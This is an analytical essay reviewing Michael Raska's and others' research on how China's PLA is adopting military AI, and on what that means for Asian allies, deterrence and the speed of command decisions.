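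Wang and colleagues looked for signs of use and found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage logistics, as well as many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. They found "only conceptual discussions" and no publicised results on faster decision-making in combat or on groups of machines working together. Secrecy could explain the lack of results, though Chinese state media readily publicise other military technology and have shown some of this too. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defence Technology had tested software with which one operator could control more than 200 drones. There is also footage of a GJ-11 drone flying alongside a crewed J-20 fighter. Both go beyond theory, but a demonstration by researchers is still far from regular training by a brigade.

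Outsiders can learn even less from parades. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes the uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones and autonomous combat aircraft that China displayed in September 2025. The display proves that China can build machines that look like these and wants the world to see them, but not that the aircraft can find a target while someone is jamming their radios.

### Raska's checklist, applied to 2026

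Raska's signs of implementation help distinguish real change from requests and displays. The first column below lists them, but he did not assign the gradings.

| Sign of implementation | Public evidence | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| New formations | The Information Support Force, founded in April 2024; "unmanned intelligent" units at the 2025 parade | Present, though the new force is mainly about networks |
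| Rewritten doctrine | A 2020 National Defence University textbook that treats intelligentized warfare as the main model of future conflict | Partial, because a textbook is not an order |
| Funding | Thousands of AI-related requests and contracts | Present, but mostly for small projects |
| Formal strategy | Targets for 2027, 2035 and mid-century; the 15th Five-Year Plan | Present |
| New branches and careers | A university for the Information Support Force, announced in June 2025, with majors such as big data and intelligent vision | Partial, with no evidence on promotion |
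| Field exercises | Drone tests by researchers; footage of a drone flying with a fighter | Weak |

The PLA has made the most progress on the signs that a government can produce by decree, and the least on the one that requires units to fight in a new way. On Raska's scale, it appears to be late in experimentation for combat uses and starting implementation in logistics and training. A sceptic could place it lower, and secret exercises could justify placing it higher.

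The newer evidence fits Raska's 2020 verdict fairly well. It can't confirm all his reasons for it, because the studies deal with AI and barely cover engines or composites. They do support his view that China trails in the most advanced technology. CSET still places it behind the United States in developing frontier AI models.

CSET warns, however, that the American lead in models doesn't guarantee that the American military will put AI to use faster than the PLA. Raska had made a similar point when he described the United States as ahead in technology but slow to change its organisations. If China copies in a year what the United States takes five years to adopt, its military will be ahead in using AI even though its research is behind. Whether the label "fast follower" should reassure anyone therefore depends on how well the PLA adopts new technology, which is what outsiders find hardest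 to see.

### Commanders and computing power

Two further constraints could slow the PLA even if its trials go well. The first is a shortage of experienced senior commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number covering AI grew more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases, so the figures reflect the position the PLA's leadership has approved for print, not necessarily what officers privately believe.

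Meanwhile the PLA has been losing the commanders it calls irreplaceable. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By August, according to Lim, five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone, and nobody had replaced Liu. Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi doesn't fully trust his officers. Nouwens likewise suggests that Chinese leaders might turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyalty, and CSET thinks the PLA wants decision aids partly to make up for weak officers.

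Xi's motives are open to interpretation, but whatever they are, the purges have made the integration problem harder than it was when Raska described it. The Joint Staff Department is at the centre of operational planning, so its chief is one of the people best placed to make the services work together, and that post is empty. The purges don't directly confirm what Raska wrote about corruption, since he was describing the arms industry and the ministry spoke only of "serious violations of discipline and law".

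The second constraint is computing power, because the PLA still depends on foreign chip technology. CSET found evidence in the PLA's requests that it wants advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Other requests were for large language models, including DeepSeek's, that had been trained on American hardware. CSET concludes that looser American export controls would make it easier for the PLA to develop and use military AI. A chip shortage would most hinder training the large models that might one day help to plan a campaign. It would matter much less for helping a drone recognise a tank, because a small model on a modest chip can do that.

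### What Ukraine's drones suggest about the PLA

Raska's recent work on drones raises a different doubt, about who in an army comes up with new ideas. In RSIS's *How to Train a Drone Warrior, with Lessons from Ukraine* (2025), he argues that military innovation in Ukraine spread through networks of creative practitioners rather than through orders from above. Ukraine's best drone units recruited gamers, software developers and other civilians, constantly altered their drones and software, and changed tactics from day to day. A league table ranked the units by results, and the best got supplies first. Robert Brovdi, one of the leading commanders, was once a grain trader. According to Raska, Brovdi's command made up less than 2 per cent of Ukraine's forces but accounted for over a third of confirmed Russian casualties in the months before he wrote.

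Raska's commentary draws lessons from this for Singapore and doesn't mention the PLA, so what follows about China is an inference. If Raska is right, an army that centralises its decisions will struggle to produce this kind of innovation, because a sergeant with a better idea needs permission to try it and some protection if it fails. Raska wants commanders to accept risk and let subordinates experiment, but officers who have watched their superiors disappear in purges have strong reasons to avoid both. The PLA's short, cheap contracts may make up for some of this, since they let it test many products quickly. But a purchasing office in peacetime learns much more slowly than a drone crew dealing with enemy jamming in combat.

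Russia's experience makes the inference less gloomy for Beijing. The Russians struggled at first against Ukraine's drone units, then adapted mainly by producing drones on an industrial scale, although their first fibre-optic drone, which resists jamming because a cable carries its signals, came from a volunteer-run accelerator. China is a world leader in making cheap drones and has more factories than Russia, so it could probably copy what Ukrainian and Russian crews have worked out and build it in enormous numbers. That would be fast following in Raska's sense, and it could be enough against an opponent that runs out of interceptors before China runs out of drones.

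## What does he expect this to mean for the rest of Asia?

Raska expects China's progress with AI to affect its neighbours largely through its effect on the United States. In his 2022 chapter on the AI wave, he asked whether Chinese or Russian advances could leave the American AI revolution "nullified – or at least weakened". Governments in Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore have long planned around American military superiority. If China can cancel that superiority, their plans are out of date, even if AI changes war much less than its enthusiasts expect.

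Superiority is a gap between two sides, so you can't tell much about it from one side's progress. Suppose American forces need 20 minutes to find a ship and fire at it, and Chinese forces need 60. If AI cuts the American time to five minutes and the Chinese time to six, both sides are much faster, but the American lead shrinks from 40 minutes to one.

China might not have to match the United States. In 2020 Raska argued that innovation has to be judged against the countermeasures it provokes, and he borrowed four ways of competing from Thomas Mahnken. A country can convince its opponent that an attack would fail, make the attack too expensive, exploit the opponent's political divisions, or make the opponent's strategy self-defeating. Raska's present-day example of the fourth is China's effort to keep American forces away from its coast. The same logic applies to AI when a cheap jammer blinds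 an expensive drone. The United States and its allies can also look for ways to counter Chinese AI, though Raska explores this possibility less.

*AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026) summarises a discussion at RSIS in February 2026, where specialists described the rivalry from the Chinese side. Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong traced Chinese anxiety to the "Third Offset Strategy", an American plan announced in 2014 to preserve the country's military lead through technology. The anxiety deepened when AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat a Go champion in 2016, and again with ChatGPT. In Zeng's account, American breakthroughs push China to develop AI faster, which alarms Washington and leads it to impose new restrictions. Raska isn't on the list of participants, though several researchers from his programme are.

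Daniel Balazs of RSIS raised a less alarming possibility at the same meeting. Some Chinese strategists may believe that their military AI makes Asia more stable, because denying the United States unchecked dominance is a form of deterrence. Balazs offered this as an idea to investigate. A neighbour in a territorial dispute with China would have good reason to doubt it.

### Forecasts of parity

In RSIS's *The Contours of Emerging Technologies and Future Warfare* (2022), Raska and Bitzinger write that China's real GDP will probably pass America's during the 2030s, with "de facto military parity" likely to follow by the 2040s. They cite no model or source for either date and don't define parity. They conclude that Washington probably can't prevent China from becoming a superpower.

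The economic forecast depends on the measure. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy overtook America's in the mid-2010s. At market exchange rates, it was about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 but less than two-thirds by 2024. Part of that fall came from American inflation and a strong dollar, so it exaggerates China's troubles. Still, to close the 2024 gap by 2039, China would have to outgrow the United States by about three percentage points a year. Its growth lead was between two and three points in 2023 and 2024, according to official figures. The forecast could still come true, especially if China's currency rises, but it looks less likely than it did in February 2022.

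The military forecast is harder to test, since the PLA still seems to be at the trial stage with AI in combat and has plenty of time before the 2040s. A bigger problem is that parity could mean several things. The local balance matters more for Japan, and China could reach parity near Taiwan long before it did so globally, because it can concentrate its forces there while the United States keeps forces all over the world.

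### Who gains from the technology

Raska and Bitzinger do not expect every country in Asia to benefit equally. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they argued that new military technologies rarely spread evenly. Some countries, possibly including Singapore, can afford to develop or buy them. Some have engineers who can turn commercial products into working military systems, while others have neither the money nor the engineers.

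In their 2022 RSIS commentary, they say success probably depends on funding, existing expertise in military and commercial research, and commitment from top leaders. Three years earlier, they had listed "institutional agility" instead of leaders' commitment. Commitment doesn't guarantee agility, because a president can order a drone programme that the army then obstructs. In his later work on Ukraine, Raska credits drone crews more than their superiors, which suggests that agility was the better choice.

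South Korea and Japan offer a rough test. At the RSIS workshop, Brian Waidelich of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, asked why Seoul appears to be ahead of Tokyo in military AI when both face similar threats, demographic pressures and doubts about American support. He pointed to South Korea's more centralised decision-making, its concrete targets for personnel and capabilities, and its practice of trying systems in demonstration units before introducing them across the force. Japan has the larger economy, so money is an unlikely explanation. Central control and firm targets are consistent with commitment from the top, while the demonstration units seem closer to agility.

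Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026) also judges Japan's progress in defence AI to be "modest and incremental", despite a strong case for using it. Japan had a national AI strategy in March 2017, four months before China published its own plan, so having a strategy document proves little about commitment. Waidelich accepted that memories of Japanese militarism may also make Japan more cautious, a factor that fits neither of Raska and Bitzinger's lists.

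Smaller forces can still find specialized uses for AI. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) describes a command system that Singapore is testing and gradually deploying. The system matches weapons to targets and proposes strikes. Raska also cites Australia's Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine that can detect and classify underwater threats by itself. Such systems could make a small country harder to attack, but they wouldn't change the balance between China and the United States.

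### Threats that cross from one domain to another

New technology also gives governments more ways to threaten each other, which Raska and Bitzinger call "cross-domain deterrence and compellence". Deterrence discourages an opponent from starting something, while compellence presses it to stop something it has already begun. A government crosses domains when it answers a move at sea, for example, with a cyberattack or economic sanctions. The domains they list include land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, underground and undersea.

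One of their proposals shows how this could work, although they don't use the label for it. Western governments could signal that they might stop exporting luxury goods, which Chinese and Russian elites prize, if harassment of other countries became intolerable. If Chinese coastguard ships were ramming another country's boats around a disputed reef, for example, Western governments could threaten Beijing's supply of watches and handbags instead of sending warships. They wouldn't reveal exactly what would trigger the embargo, in the hope that China would stay well short of it.

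This may be too hopeful. Officials who badly want the reef may decide they can live without the handbags. A secret limit also gives Beijing a reason to run small tests, and each unpunished test suggests that the limit is higher than it had feared.

Links between domains can spread a crisis as well as prevent one. CSCAP (2026), a network of security institutes in the Asia-Pacific, warns that interference with a satellite or a computer network can now more easily set off a military response elsewhere. It thinks this adds strain in Northeast Asia, where missile tests are frequent and forces stay at high readiness, but doesn't think it undermines deterrence there.

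Raska expects much of the rivalry to stay below open war, because a war between countries with nuclear weapons and long-range precision missiles could easily escalate. Disinformation, cyberattacks, economic pressure and paramilitary forces let a government gain influence or territory in steps too small for anyone to start a war over. He and Bitzinger give the example of Chinese influence operations aimed at journalists, academics and local politicians in Japan. To counter such operations, they would rely first on an informed public, backed by punishments such as the luxury embargo.

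### What allies have to plan for

Raska wrote in 2020 that American allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, must also plan for possible American involvement in a conflict with China in the East or South China Sea. They might face ballistic missiles, submarines, weapons of mass destruction and attacks on their satellites and networks, or a long series of small clashes in places full of civilians.

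Money for both dangers comes from the same budget, but they require different equipment, since a submarine is little use against a crowd of fishing boats and a patrol boat won't survive a missile attack. Raska wants armed forces that can change their posture quickly, and officers and ordinary soldiers who understand how war is changing and what the law allows them to do. This is sensible advice, but he doesn't say how to divide the budget.

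He and Bitzinger also thought that shared technology might bring allies closer, because their equipment has to work together. Raska has since become much less confident about American help. In *Rethinking Asia-Europe's Security and the Search for a "Third Way"*, written for the Asan Security Quarterly after the American National Security Strategy of December 2025, he urges allies to keep their alliances while building alternatives.

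He mainly fears simultaneous crises in Europe and Asia. The United States would have to send its scarcest weapons and surveillance systems to one region, leaving its allies in the other to hold out alone. He recommends studying Finland, which combines conscription and decentralised supplies with close cooperation between soldiers and civilians. He bases part of his case on Ukraine's endurance, although Raska (2023) had cautioned in *The Russia-Ukraine War* that the war's unique features limit how far others can generalise from it. He also wants Asian and European governments to cooperate on cybersecurity, space, supply chains and rules for military AI. He considers European warships' visits to Asia mostly symbolic.

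Raska's focus has changed substantially since 2020, when he was mostly asking what American involvement would demand of allies. He now also asks what they would do without it. If American forces don't come, it hardly matters to Japan whether China has erased the American lead in AI.

Australia has held on to its alliance with the United States while hedging. Dean and Hicks, in *Australia and the Second Trump Administration*, explain that the country's 2023 defence review accepted the end of American primacy and concluded that the United States would become even more important. A 2025 poll found that only 36 per cent of Australians trusted the United States to act responsibly, yet 80 per cent supported the alliance. Australia has also raised defence spending, sought long-range weapons and worked more closely with Japan, South Korea, India and Indonesia. Dean helped run the review's secretariat,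 so he isn't a detached judge of its reasoning. Australia's policy is close to Raska's "Third Way", though Australia has more faith in Washington.

### Decisions at machine speed

AI may leave commanders in any military less time to think. Raska discussed this problem in two pieces in 2025, a commentary in January and a policy note in April. Both concern advanced militaries in general, so neither is evidence of how the PLA makes decisions. He doesn't mention China in the commentary, and in the note he names it only as one of three rivals, with the United States and Russia, in a race for military technology.

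Both build on the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which the American fighter pilot John Boyd developed from his experience of air combat. A pilot observes an enemy aircraft, orients himself by working out what it is doing, decides on a manoeuvre, acts, and then starts again. If he completes the loop faster than his opponent, the opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

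In *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?*, Raska (2025) explains how AI can shorten every step of the OODA loop. Drones, satellites and radars gather the data. Software combines it, picks out threats and recommends a response, and automated systems can carry it out. He says that in Ukraine, AI can search drone footage in seconds, a task that might take people hours.

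Raska expects "Super-OODA loops" to emerge over the next two decades, with machines handling much of the cycle and people mostly setting the goals and limits. He uses "super" to mean that the loop has a different structure, without implying that it is better, and he admits that the idea is still largely theoretical. The clearest case for it is missile defence. If a missile covers 100 kilometres a minute and a radar first detects it 500 kilometres away, the defenders have five minutes to identify it, choose an interceptor and fire.

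Raska worries most about handing over orientation, which Boyd considered the heart of the loop, to machines. Software trained on past events may be quick but wrong when an enemy does something new or feeds it false data. Raska calls the resulting confusion the "digital fog of war". Commanders have plenty of information but can't tell how the machines reached their conclusions or whether to believe them. A mistake could kill civilians or widen a war before anyone has time to reconsider, and it might be unclear whether to blame the developer, the commander or the government.

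In Raska's April note he cites James Johnson's warning that automation could push orientation aside. He is more cautious here than he was about the loop in 2022. He recommends four safeguards:

- Military schools should teach officers how AI can fail and how to question its advice.
- Armed forces should make people clearly responsible for every stage of the loop and give commanders the means to override the software.
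- Developers should check their data and test their systems against deliberate deception.
- International rules should cover the software used for intelligence and command as well as autonomous weapons.

The override is the hardest of these to make work. If a commander has five minutes to act and needs ten to understand the software's advice, he can't make an informed decision to overrule it. Raska recognises that systems designed for speed put this power at risk, but he doesn't say how much speed an army should give up to keep it. An army could reserve full automation for narrow defensive jobs, such as shooting down missiles, and slow down any decision that could widen a war. But rivalry makes such restraint difficult, because each side fears that the other will skip the check and shoot first.

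At the RSIS workshop, Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University said that the PLA's intelligence travels up separate channels, often directly to Xi Jinping, which can create bottlenecks. If he is right, the PLA could use AI to spot a target in seconds and still wait hours for an important decision.

International rules would need China's agreement, and the workshop gave little reason to expect China to accept binding ones. According to Seow, Zhang Qiaochu of the European University Institute said that China's foreign ministry wants the country to look like a responsible power, while its defence ministry is reluctant to discuss limits on military AI. She said Beijing prefers flexible, non-binding arrangements because it worries that binding rules could hold back its military AI during its intense rivalry with the United States. Benjamin Ho of RSIS saw limited political will in Washington as well.
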